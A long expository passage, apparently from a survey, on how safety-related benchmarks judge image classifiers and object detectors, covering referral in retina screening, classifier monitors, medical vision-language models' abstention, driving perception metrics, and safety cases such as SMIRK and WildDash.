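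The 2019 benchmark had used Indian photographs from the same collection and reached the opposite conclusion about MC dropout. The ensemble of MC dropout networks performed best on these photographs, and referring half the images raised its accuracy from 79.4% to 87.1%. The later study used a larger network and prepared the images differently. A good referral curve therefore seems to depend on the particular trained system and patient population, so choosing a method by name is risky.

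A clinic with some labelled images of its own can reduce this problem. Band and colleagues set aside 733 Indian photographs and used them, together with American ones, to choose each network's settings. They did not train the networks on these Indian photographs, but both accuracy and referral on the Indian test photographs improved markedly.

### Catching mistakes on digits and traffic signs

Other researchers add a separate program that flags the classifier's untrustworthy answers. *SafetyCage* (Johnsen and Remonato, 2024) describes one that records the network's internal values for training images the network classifies correctly, then flags any new image whose values are unusually far from those typical of its assigned class.

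On MNIST, their classifier misread 196 of 10,000 digits. SafetyCage flagged 117 of these, along with 526 digits that the classifier had read correctly. A person would thus have to check 643 digits (6.4%) to lower the error rate on the rest from 2.0% to 0.8%. A similar network from the 1990s, in the rejection table given earlier, did better. It lowered its error rate from 1.6% to 0.5% by rejecting only 3.2% of the digits, based solely on the gap between its two highest scores.

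Johnsen and Remonato also tested SafetyCage on CIFAR-10, using a deliberately untuned classifier that was only 49% accurate. SafetyCage did about as well as random guessing, because it relies on correct answers clustering together inside the network, and in this classifier they no longer did. Both tests use ordinary images from the same source as the training images, so they cannot show whether SafetyCage would detect fog or a new kind of object.

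In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested three monitors, which examined the network's input, its inner layers and its output. They ran the monitors on 79 test sets made from CIFAR-10 and two collections of traffic signs. The sets covered five kinds of problem: new classes, noise, corrupted images, changes such as snow or rotation, and adversarial examples.

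They scored the monitors by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for a random one and −1 for one that is always wrong. Most scores were close to 0. The monitor that examined the input scored 0.81 on German traffic signs in heavy snow but −0.28 on the same signs in thick fog, so testing it only in snow would have made it look excellent.

Ferreira and colleagues also measured what happened to the whole system when a monitor could cancel the classifier's answers. On ordinary images, every monitor made it worse:

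| System | German traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| With input monitor | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| With inner-layer monitor | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| With output monitor | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The monitors cancelled too many correct answers. This second score makes the benchmark more useful, because a monitor can detect many odd images and still make a car worse at reading road signs.

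The benchmark's 79 test sets all come from three collections, and the classifier was always a small LeNet-type network, so the benchmark is less broad than it appears. Badly chosen thresholds may also have caused some of the failures. In one test, the output monitor flagged 99% of ordinary German signs, and Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that other thresholds would have given different results. The study is good evidence that a monitor can fail outside the conditions its inventors tried, but weak evidence that all such monitors must fail.

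A monitor also has to beat the simplest alternative, which is to refer every image whose top score is low. Scholz, Hauer and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*. They trained a second network to recognise the images on which a traffic sign classifier does badly. These are their results per 1,000 signs:

| Method | Signs rejected | Mistakes left | Error rate among answered signs |
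|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 0 | 95 | 9.5% |
| Reject if the top score is below 80% | 148 | 23 | 2.7% |
| Second network | 447 | 21 | 3.8% |

The second network rejected three times as many signs but left about the same number of mistakes, and it rejected every example of three types of sign. But it caught some mistakes that the classifier had scored highly, which a threshold on that score can never do. Whether this is worth the extra rejections depends on how harmful those confident mistakes are, which the comparison does not measure.

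Larger studies also support the simple threshold. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) compared many methods on many kinds of failure and found that the classifier's own top score worked best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that no advanced method beat it consistently across medical datasets. MC dropout's large advantage on the 2019 retina benchmark therefore looks like an exception. In RETINA, the ordinary network was larger and better, and its accuracy after referring half the American photographs was only 1.5 points below MC dropout's.

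### Correcting mistakes without asking

A system could also try to correct its own doubtful answers. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates proposed this in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* in May 2026. Their base classifier sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, four benign and three malignant. A second program uses the classifier's seven probabilities to predict whether its answer is wrong. If so, a third predicts whether the classifier has confused benign with malignant. If it has, the system switches to the most probable diagnosis in the other group without consulting a doctor.

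On 1,512 test images, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 83.5%. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates report that dangerous errors fell by 34.1%, from 220 to 145, counting confusions between benign and malignant in either direction. Their detailed counts give a different picture:

| Mistake | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign lesion called malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Malignant lesion called benign | 67 | 70 |
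| Benign lesion given another benign diagnosis | 64 | 78 |
| Malignant lesion given another malignant diagnosis | 30 | 27 |

The whole improvement was in false alarms. The number of missed cancers rose by three, which could easily be chance, but it certainly did not fall by a third. The classifier got 97 malignant lesions wrong both before and after the correction. If confusions within the malignant and benign groups are harmless, the correction helps only if a missed cancer is less than 26 times as bad as a false alarm, because it removed 78 false alarms and added three misses.

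Errors within the two groups rose from 94 to 105. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates consider this a good sign because, they argue, the system had turned severe errors, such as calling a malignant lesion benign, into milder ones. For skin lesions, the increase came entirely from benign lesions. Some that the classifier had called malignant now had the wrong benign diagnosis, which is a milder error, but this change did not help patients with cancer.

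The method did better on microscope images of prostate tissue, where the number of cancerous samples called benign fell from 136 to 115. So it can reduce misses, but a single count of "dangerous errors" doesn't show whether it has. On the skin images, about a third of the answers the second program flagged as wrong were correct. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates suggest that future work pass ambiguous cases to people.

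### Language models that interpret medical images

Many newer systems are language models that can also read images. They can state their confidence in words or say that they can't answer, but the evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that they aren't good at abstaining.

*Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) tested MedGemma-27B, an open medical model, on microscope images of bowel tissue. The model gave almost the same confidence every time. Compared with referring images at random, referring them by confidence changed the area under the referral curve by −0.004 on one set of images and +0.037 on another. A rule that used only the predicted tissue type did better on both sets. Telling the model to lower its confidence for ambiguous images changed its average confidence by 0.0007.

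Given the same instructions, the general-purpose model that MedGemma is based on gave more useful confidence figures than MedGemma did, so medical training does not guarantee better abstention. The study could not establish that the medical training caused the difference.

A smaller version of the model failed an easier test. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) describes covering the lesion in 200 skin photographs, leaving nothing to diagnose. MedGemma-4B still gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases, usually basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When it had to describe the image before deciding, it abstained in 72% of cases but still gave a diagnosis in the other 28%.

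Both results are for fairly small open models. The strongest models may do better, but larger models have the problem too. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a general test with images and text, reports poor calibration and limited abstention in leading models, and a trade-off between answering well and abstaining well. On written medical questions, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When to Abstain* that even very accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain. Giving the models an explicit option to abstain helped much more than using a larger model.

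Training may also help models know when to ask a human. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to train a model to state better-calibrated confidence in its X-ray reports. The aim is to let radiologists check only the doubtful reports.

A model's abstention rate does not show whether it abstains on the cases it would get wrong, as *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) points out. A model that declined a random 20% of images would have a respectable abstention rate but a flat referral curve. The kind of help a model asks for also matters. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separates asking for more information about the patient from handing the case to a clinician. If a retina photograph is blurred, the model may need to ask only for a new one, which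 does not require a specialist.

### What if the expert is wrong or busy?

Referral curves leave the referred images out of the score, and so say nothing about what happens to those patients. An expert may make mistakes, or may not have time to look. If a share τ of the images goes to an expert, the accuracy of the classifier and expert together is

(1 − τ) × accuracy on the kept images + τ × expert's accuracy on the referred images.

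In RETINA, the ensemble of MC dropout networks was 97.8% accurate on the American photographs it kept after referring half to an expert. With a perfect expert, overall accuracy would be 98.9%. With an expert who labelled 90% of the referred images correctly, it would be 93.9%, only slightly above the ensemble's 91.6% alone. The ensemble would have labelled about 85.4% of the referred images correctly, so an expert who did worse than that would lower overall accuracy. The referred images are the hardest for the ensemble, and many may be hard for doctors too.

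RETINA cannot measure how good the expert would be, because its labels are a specialist's grades. Band and colleagues acknowledge that some of these grades are wrong. A benchmark could measure the expert's contribution by having other doctors grade the referred images independently and comparing all the grades with a more reliable diagnosis, but that would cost much more than reusing existing labels.

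Chow's rule can account for an expert who makes mistakes. If the expert's time costs 0.02 and the expert is wrong 5% of the time, asking costs about 0.07 in total, so the classifier should answer whenever its top probability is above 93%. The expert's error rate will differ between a clear photograph and a blurred one, so each image needs its own cost of asking, c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the rule in that form.

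Limited time is easier to account for, because a clinic can read the curve at the referral rate its doctors have time for. For every 1,000 American photographs, the MC dropout ensemble's first 500 referrals removed about 73 mistakes, or one for every seven referrals, assuming that the doctor was always right. The next 200 removed only about six, or one for every 32. A clinic short of doctors might reasonably stop at 500 or well before.

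## How do driving benchmarks judge which errors matter?

Missing a pedestrian can be harmless or fatal, depending on how far away the pedestrian is and how fast the car is going. A car travelling at 14 m/s (about 31 mph) takes nearly six seconds to reach someone 80 metres ahead, so a detector that misses the person in one image can still find them in many later ones. If the person is 8 metres ahead, the car reaches them in about half a second.

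A fixed table of costs can't make this distinction. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, proposed such a table for traffic, where more plus signs mean a more serious mistake:

| True class | Labelled pedestrian | Labelled vehicle | Labelled background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Correct | ++ | ++++ |
| Vehicle | + | Correct | +++ |
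| Background | + | + | Correct |

In the table, the worst mistake is to label a pedestrian "background", which means that nothing is there, because a pedestrian has no protection in a crash. The table contains no numbers, so developers still have to decide how much worse four plus signs are than one. A missed pedestrian gets four plus signs at any distance, and a phantom pedestrian gets one whether it appears beside the road or directly in front of a fast car.

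### What the usual detection scores measure

Driving software must locate and classify objects, so an object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence score. The benchmark matches these boxes with boxes that people have drawn, usually by how much they overlap or how close their centres are. A real object without a matching box is a miss, and a reported box without a matching object is a false alarm.

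Accuracy doesn't work here because, as Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, point out, every image contains infinitely many boxes that a detector should not report. Benchmarks use these scores instead:

- Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object.
- Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds.
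- Average precision summarises the precision at every level of recall, as the confidence threshold changes. Mean average precision is its average over all classes.

If a scene contains ten cars and a detector reports nine boxes, eight of them correct, its precision is 89% and its recall is 80%. Both scores are the same whether the two missed cars are parked behind the vehicle or braking in front of it.

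Much of the research on this problem uses nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Its main score, the nuScenes Detection Score, is half mean average precision and half a combination of errors in properties such as position, size, direction and speed. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) tested this score by deleting five vehicles from each scene. The score was roughly the same whether the deleted vehicles were near or distant, fast or slow.

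Overlap has a similar weakness. Suppose a detector places the box for a 10-metre lorry 2 metres too close to the car, or 2 metres too far away. In both cases the predicted and true boxes share 8 metres out of a combined 12, an overlap of 67%. But the second error marks the nearest 2 metres of the lorry as empty road.

In *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Liao, Cheng and colleagues require each box a detector predicts to cover the whole object as seen from the car, and to be no farther away than the object. Although Cheng had helped write the 2018 table of class penalties, this requirement ignores the object's class, with the researchers arguing that a car should avoid hitting anything. A detector could meet the requirement by placing every box directly in front of the car, which would then never move, so they recommend also using an ordinary accuracy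 score.

### Comparing planned paths

Philion and colleagues judge an error by how much it changes the car's plans. Their metric, planning KL-divergence (PKL), works in three steps:

1. They train a neural network on recorded driving to predict where a car will go over the next four seconds or so. Its input is a map and the objects around the car during the previous two seconds.
2. They run this planner once with the true objects and once with the detector's output. Each run gives a probability for every 30-centimetre square the car might occupy at each moment.
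3. They measure how far the second set of probabilities differs from the first.

If P(x) is the probability of position x given the true objects, and Q(x) is its probability given the detected ones, the difference at each moment is

the sum over all positions of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

PKL adds up these differences over the planning period. Suppose the planner gives the car a 90% chance of stopping before a crossing and a 10% chance of driving on. If missing a pedestrian reverses these probabilities, the difference is about 1.76. If missing a parked car changes them only to 89% and 11%, the difference is about 0.0005.

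PKL treated the deleted vehicles more sensibly than the nuScenes score did, giving larger penalties for missing near and fast ones. Philion and colleagues also asked online workers which of two sets of errors in the same scene was more dangerous, choosing pairs on which PKL and the nuScenes score disagreed. In 730 responses covering 75 scenes, the workers agreed with PKL 79% of the time. This is evidence that PKL matches people's intuitions about danger, but some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task, and nobody checked the answers against crashes.

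PKL also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the car gets no new information during the planning period, so an error that the detector would correct in the next image can count heavily. It also assumes that other road users do not react. The planner is only approximate. The position it rated most likely was 1.27 metres from the true one on average, which is a large error when passing a cyclist.

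The size of a change in a car's plan doesn't always match how dangerous it is. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) compares a car that makes a wide detour around a phantom traffic cone with one that swerves slightly and hits a real cone. The detour changes the car's path more, but the collision does more harm.

Li and Yang therefore use the planner's estimate of how good each action is. Their score measures how much an error reduces the best action's estimated advantage over the alternatives. In one of their examples, a car can drive on or brake hard. Hitting a cone carries a penalty of 10, and braking hard carries a penalty of 5. The cone is beside the car's path, so driving on has no penalty and is better by 5. If the detector places the cone in the path, driving on appears to carry a penalty of 10, so braking appears better by 5. The error shifts the comparison by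 10 and makes the car brake unnecessarily.

This method can also account for whether the car could have stopped. Li and Yang imagine a car travelling at 14 m/s that needs about 30 metres to stop because its planner limits braking for comfort. Their score treats missing a stationary obstacle at 30 metres as worse than missing it at 20, because at 20 metres the car would hit it anyway. A second car brakes harder and needs only about 20 metres, so missing an obstacle 25 metres away could cause an avoidable crash.

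However, braking can still make an unavoidable crash less severe. If the first car's 30-metre stopping distance includes about 5.5 metres before the brakes take effect, starting to brake 20 metres away would cut its impact speed from 14 m/s to about 9 m/s. That could save a pedestrian's life, so a planner that considers only whether a collision occurs is a poor way to judge such an error. Uber's planner had a similar fault before the Tempe crash, since it did not brake hard when it could no longer avoid a collision.

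Ten drivers judged 258 pairs of scenes in which the metrics ranked the errors differently. They preferred Li and Yang's score to PKL 61% of the time and to the nuScenes score 82% of the time. Li and Yang warn that scores from different planners are not comparable. A developer could improve a detector's score by changing the planner, without detecting any more pedestrians.

The Object Criticality Model takes a simpler approach, weighting each object by its distance, whether it is on a collision course, and the time until a collision. Rønnestad and colleagues compared this model with PKL and concluded that developers should use both, because each captures different aspects of safety.

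### Combining objects and lanes

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, combine the danger from missed objects with the danger from misjudging the lane. Their object score depends on how urgent it is to detect each object and how bad a collision would be. If a collision is t seconds away, its urgency is

1 / (1 + e^(3 × (t − 2.5))).

This gives 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. Separate rules cover near misses, vehicles approaching from behind, and pedestrians, who can change direction suddenly. A pedestrian within a certain distance always has an urgency of 1. At normal walking speed this distance is 5 to 6 metres, however fast the car is going.

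EPSM estimates the severity of a collision using statistical models of real crashes, which for pedestrians take into account the car's speed and the person's age. It multiplies severity by urgency and gives the worst errors extra weight, so that many correct detections cannot hide one dangerous miss.

The severity scale has a serious flaw because it treats some plainly harmful collisions as harmless. Gamerdinger and colleagues give a collision a severity below 0.4 and treat it as having "no harming effects" if the pedestrian's probability of serious injury is below 50%, even if it is 45%.

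The lane score considers how far ahead the system detects the lane, how far off-centre its estimate is, and whether the error could take the car into oncoming traffic. EPSM combines the two scores in a way that stays close to the worse one:

combined score = 1 − (((1 − object score)⁵ + (1 − lane score)⁵) / 2)^(1/5).

An object score of 0.9 and a lane score of 0.3 give a result of about 0.39, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.60. A final adjustment accounts for how the two kinds of error interact. For example, missing an object is worse if the car has also misjudged its lane and might steer towards the object.

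Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 crash scenarios from DeepAccident, a dataset made for predicting accidents. They used simulated detectors whose errors they could control.

| Score | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for objects | 0.974 | 0.800 |
| F1 for lanes | 0.869 | 0.800 |
| EPSM object score | 0.697 | 0.019 |
| EPSM lane score | 0.542 | 0.000 |
| EPSM final score | 0.552 | 0.012 |

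In one scenario, the detector missed a car approaching from the left on a collision course. The object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the car came closer, while F1, which doesn't account for how dangerous a miss is, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

The averages are less informative. The two scores use different scales, so an F1 of 0.974 and an EPSM score of 0.552 do not contradict each other. Every scenario also ended in a crash, regardless of what the simulated detector reported. The test therefore shows that EPSM responds to dangerous misses, but not that a detector with a higher EPSM score would crash less often.

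### How hard would the car have to brake?

A score of 0.552 has no obvious physical meaning. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead estimate the braking or steering that an error could require. They propose three measures:

- Maximum Deceleration Rate is the hardest braking needed at any moment to avoid an object that the detector has missed.
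- False Speed Reduction is the speed the car would lose by braking for a phantom object.
- Lateral Evasion Acceleration is the smallest sideways acceleration that would steer the car clear.

For an object ahead moving at a constant speed, the required braking is

a = d² / (2 × (R − d × t)),

where d is how much faster the car is going than the object, R is the distance between them and t is the reaction time, which Kaul and colleagues set at 0.3 seconds. For a car travelling at 14 m/s towards a stationary object, the formula and their severity zones give these results:

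| Distance | Braking needed | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 1.3 m/s² | Safe |
| 30 m | 3.8 m/s² | Moderate |
| 25 m | 4.7 m/s² | Critical |
| 20 m | 6.2 m/s² | Imminent |
| 8 m | Above the 10 m/s² limit | Imminent |

Unlike the table of class penalties, this measure clearly separates a miss at 80 metres from one at 8.

Kaul and colleagues tested three detection systems on nuScenes. They found that 70% to 84% of missed objects were in the safe zone when measured by Maximum Deceleration Rate, and 76% to 93% of phantom detections were in it when measured by False Speed Reduction. A raw count of errors therefore greatly overstates how many are dangerous.

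It can also hide differences between systems. The table gives the results for cars and counts an error that lasts for several images as one error. "Critical" includes the imminent zone.

| System | Missed cars | Critical misses | Phantom cars | Critical phantoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 4,816 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 3,468 |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 454 |

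CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than AB3DMOT but fewer critical ones, and its total False Speed Reduction was about a third lower. On a second dataset, Argoverse 2, AB3DMOT had the lower total. Kaul and colleagues used the same confidence threshold for all three systems. Because a given confidence score does not mean the same thing in each system, a different threshold might change the comparison.

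The count of critical misses is much too high. About 90% of the missed cars counted as critical on nuScenes were off the vehicle's path, and their median sideways distance was more than 20 metres. The braking formula uses only the distance ahead, so it relies on a separate test to exclude objects the vehicle could not hit.

That test checks whether the car and the object could meet within five seconds if either changed speed or direction. It assumes each could accelerate sideways at up to 2 m/s², so after five seconds the area each vehicle might occupy extends almost 26 metres to either side. Two cars on parallel roads 50 metres apart can therefore count as a possible collision, even with a wall between them.

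Kaul and colleagues also tried a stricter test, which predicts one path for each of the two vehicles and checks whether they would collide. This cut critical misses of cars and trucks from 2,946 to 47. But the stricter test can overlook real dangers, such as a car about to turn across the road. If 90% of the original critical misses of cars were off the path, roughly 240 were on or near it, so the stricter test must have excluded most of those too. Neither total is a reliable count of dangerous misses, and changing the assumed motion changed the count by a factor of more than 60.

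The other two measures also need careful interpretation. The highest False Speed Reduction on nuScenes was 200 m/s, or about 450 mph, which is more speed than any car on the road could lose. The measure multiplies the average braking by the phantom's duration, but the recorded car never slowed down for the phantom, so the calculation keeps adding more braking. The result can still help rank phantoms by how disruptive they are.

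Lateral Evasion Acceleration can make a serious miss look harmless. In one scene, a detector missed a car directly ahead for 19 seconds. Avoiding the car by braking would have required the maximum 10 m/s², but steering around it would have required a lateral acceleration of only about 0.5 m/s², which is in the safe zone. The measure does not check whether the next lane is empty, so a low value does not show that steering would have been safe.

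Kaul and colleagues recommend using their measures to find errors that deserve a closer look, not to certify a car as safe. This seems the right use, since a reviewer can quickly dismiss an error involving a car on the other side of a wall, but would struggle to find one dangerous miss among thousands of harmless ones.

### Hazards without a label

All these metrics require labels for the objects a detector should find. The standard nuScenes detection task has ten classes, including cars, pedestrians and barriers. If a mattress falls off a van and the dataset has no label for it, a detector can miss it without losing any points.

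Some datasets are built around such hazards. Lost and Found (2016) has 2,104 labelled images of small obstacles on roads, such as crates and other lost cargo. SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) has one test set of 100 images with unusual objects anywhere in the scene, and another of 327 images with obstacles on the road ahead. CODA (2022) has 1,500 driving scenes with about four unusual objects in each, from more than 30 categories.

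In SegmentMeIfYouCan, a program scores every pixel by how likely it is to belong to an unusual object. One measure is the share of ordinary pixels that the program wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unusual ones. But pixel-based measures give large objects more weight. If the only unusual objects in a test set were a cow covering 99,000 pixels and a brick covering 1,000, a program could find 99% of the unusual pixels and miss the brick completely. The benchmark therefore also evaluates detection object by object.

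CODA scores detectors by average recall, which combines how many objects they find with how accurately they place the boxes. When CODA was released, standard detectors trained on large driving datasets reached at most 12.8%. That result is now old, but it shows how poorly detectors trained on common objects detected rare ones.

These datasets add missing labels, but their main scores do not depend on the car's speed or stopping distance. A crate 10 metres ahead and one 50 metres ahead are both simply obstacles. To estimate the danger, developers would have to apply a criticality metric to the rare objects and accept its assumptions about motion.

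### Do these scores predict crashes?

A metric designed around safety is useful for choosing a detector only if detectors with better scores crash less. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested this by putting 16 detectors into the same simulated car. Each drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in heavy traffic. The researchers then compared each detector's scores with its number of collisions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score predicted the number of collisions perfectly. (The table ignores minus signs, since a good detection score should go with fewer crashes.)

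| Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|
| Average precision, with nearer objects weighted more | 0.955 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.903 |
| Average distance between planned paths | 0.770 |
| Distance between the ends of planned paths | 0.653 |

Giving more weight to nearby objects improved the prediction, while comparing planned paths made it worse. The path measures were simpler than PKL, so the result doesn't test PKL directly, but it fits Li and Yang's objection that a changed path is not the same as harm.

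With only 16 detectors, these differences are uncertain. If the detectors were independent, a correlation of 0.903 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.74 to 0.97, which includes 0.955. But they were not fully independent, because they were eight designs, each tested halfway through training and at the end. Including half-trained detectors may also have made prediction easier, since any sensible score can separate a poor detector from a good one. Schreier and colleagues used only one planner, and another might respond to errors differently.

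A second set of simulations gives more support to safety-weighted scores. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report how strongly each score correlated with collision rate in their earlier tests. The correlation was 0.699 for mean average precision and 0.806 for the nuScenes Detection Score. It was 0.814 for their own measure, which checks whether a box covers the side of the object facing the car, and 0.925 for the average of that measure and the nuScenes score.

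Both studies suggest that average precision can predict collisions better with a simple adjustment for an object's position relative to the car. But ordinary average precision predicted collisions much better in the first study than in the second, so its usefulness seems to depend on the detectors, the planner and the simulated traffic. Neither study tested EPSM or the braking and steering measures.

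Liao and colleagues also trained a driving system with more weight on the parts of objects nearest the car. The collision rate, averaged over ten training runs, fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but the nuScenes Detection Score also fell slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%. This suggests that the ordinary score can favour the less safe system. However, the researchers measured collisions by comparing planned paths with recorded traffic, in which other drivers could not react to the car.

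Liao and colleagues' forecast of real crashes deserves much less confidence than the simulated correlations. They estimate that giving driverless cars data from roadside sensors could reduce collisions at a typical junction from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. They assume that collisions fall linearly as the detection score rises, and they choose several of the numbers themselves. If the junction had few enough collisions to begin with, the same formula would give zero collisions with the sensors. They acknowledge that their assumptions are strong.

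Better evidence would require many more crashes, which are rare even in simulation. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tests a method that uses the car's planner to decide where its detector should look. Over 465 simulated drives, the new method had two preventable collisions, while the alternatives each had five to eight. If two methods were equally safe, ten collisions would split at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11% of the time, so even the largest of these differences could easily be chance. Unnecessary hard braking was significantly less frequent with the new method than with the alternatives, but the paper treats this as evidence about braking behaviour, not safety.

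## How is a test set designed to support a safety claim?

Most of the benchmarks described so far were built from existing images, such as census forms, mushroom photographs or eye-screening records. Safety engineers instead start by defining where a system will operate, listing the ways it could hurt someone there, and working out what it must recognise and how reliably. They collect test images only after that. The test results become part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use.

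### A pedestrian detector with a pass mark

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the image-recognition part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York procedure that calls for 34 pieces of evidence.

The safety case for SMIRK starts with the operating conditions. SMIRK is for single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. Elaine Herzberg was crossing a wide city road at night, so the safety case would not cover her situation.

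At a workshop, the team identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and "ghost braking" for something that is not a pedestrian. They rated a miss as more severe, but a driver can still brake after a miss and can do almost nothing when the car brakes by itself. This may explain why SMIRK's limits are stricter for false alarms. SMIRK is allowed to miss the pedestrian in up to 7% of images within 50 metres, but can average only one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres. This reasoning assumes an attentive driver, which Uber's test car in Tempe did not have.

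The table follows the first hazard from the workshop to the final test.

| Step | SMIRK |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car does not brake for a pedestrian |
| What the system must recognise | Any pedestrian who, according to the radar, is less than four seconds from a collision |
| How reliably | Misses in at most 7% of images within 50 metres |
| What the data must include | Every type of pedestrian in the operating conditions |
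| Test images | Three simulated people whom the developers had not used: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker |
| Result | Misses in 3.2% of images |

The simulator offered eight human figures. The team put each one through 616 scenarios with different walking speeds, directions and distances from the car. They used three figures for development, two for internal tests and three for the final test. Engineers from a company that had not worked on the classifier ran the final test. Its 208,884 images show only three figures, so they are weak evidence about how SMIRK would handle other figures.

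The overall miss rate also hides a problem. SMIRK has a second network, part of what the team calls a safety cage, which rejects objects that look unlike the training images. Without it, SMIRK made about two false detections per 1,000 images, twice the limit. With it, the figure fell to 0.15. But the second network also rejected people:

| Figure | Misses without the second network | Misses with it |
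|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Woman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Most of the child's misses were more than 80 metres away, outside the operating conditions. The additional misses caused by the second network were all within 50 metres. If each figure appears in about a third of the roughly 87,000 pedestrian images at that distance, SMIRK missed the construction worker in about 9% of them, which is above the 7% limit. SMIRK passed only because the requirement averages over all three figures. Borg and colleagues published a detailed breakdown by distance for the child, whom they considered the hardest case, but not for the worker.

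The 7% limit is another weak point because the team adapted it from earlier research instead of calculating it from an acceptable number of injuries. Readers can check that SMIRK met the limit, but they can't check that the limit is low enough.

Another limit was looser in the test than in the requirements. The requirements allowed SMIRK to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences, while the test allowed 3%. The result was 2.3%, so SMIRK passed the test but failed the requirement as written.

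### A checklist of visual hazards

A simulator contains only what its users put into it. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their scenes hardly varied, so they tested SMIRK on very few objects that it could have mistaken for a person. Developers need a systematic way to identify what is missing.

In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues borrowed a method from the chemical industry called hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP). Engineers divide a plant into parts and list the properties of each part, such as pressure. They then combine each property with guide words such as "more", "less" and "no", and ask what could go wrong.

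For computer vision, the parts were light sources, the medium the light passes through, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. The team combined 52 properties with 17 guide words, which gave 884 combinations. After a year's work they had 947 entries, including these:

- "More" light than expected can overexpose an object.
- "No" texture on an object can leave a program with nothing to match between two images.
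- Similar objects at regular intervals can lead a program to confuse one with another.

The checklist can show what an existing test set lacks. The team applied it to stereo vision, in which a program estimates distances by comparing images from two cameras. Experts judged 289 of the entries relevant and looked for them in three popular test sets.

| Test set | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
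|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006, indoor scenes | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014, indoor scenes | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI, road scenes | 194 | 76 | 26% |

The newer Middlebury set has fewer images than the older one but covers more hazards, so a larger test set is not necessarily more thorough.

The hazards also made the task harder. Across six programs and three test sets, error rates in the areas the experts had marked were 1.05 to 2.23 times those in the whole images. The KITTI results are less reliable because the laser scanner that measured the true distances also has trouble with reflections and very dark materials, so many of the hazardous areas had no correct answer to compare with.

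Checklist coverage is only a rough measure of a test set's quality. A single image with glare is enough to count glare as covered, and every hazard counts equally, regardless of how common or dangerous it is.

### Choosing images because they are difficult

In *WildDash*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues used the checklist to build a new test set for driving. They sorted the relevant hazards into ten groups, including blur, overexposure, a dirty windscreen, and rain, snow or fog. They then searched dashcam videos from around the world for frames containing these hazards, and rated each hazard in each frame as absent, mild or severe.

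The benchmark has 141 road images and 15 "negative" images that fall outside the program's task, such as an aquarium, an anthill and an upside-down street. On the negative images, a program should mark its answer as invalid, but it also gets credit for a sensible label, such as "road" for the road in the upside-down street.

Programs label every pixel, and their score is the average overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class. The team trained the same kind of network on three sets of images:

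| Training images | Score on Cityscapes | Score on WildDash |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, 2,975 images from Germany and Switzerland | 63.8% | 15.4% |
| Mapillary Vistas, a similar number from many countries | 44.8% | 27.4% |
| Mapillary Vistas, 18,000 images | 46.3% | 29.8% |

The network that scored best on Cityscapes scored worst on WildDash. By contrast, rankings hardly changed on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. Training on more varied images raised the WildDash score by 12 points, while training on about six times as many images raised it by only 2.4.

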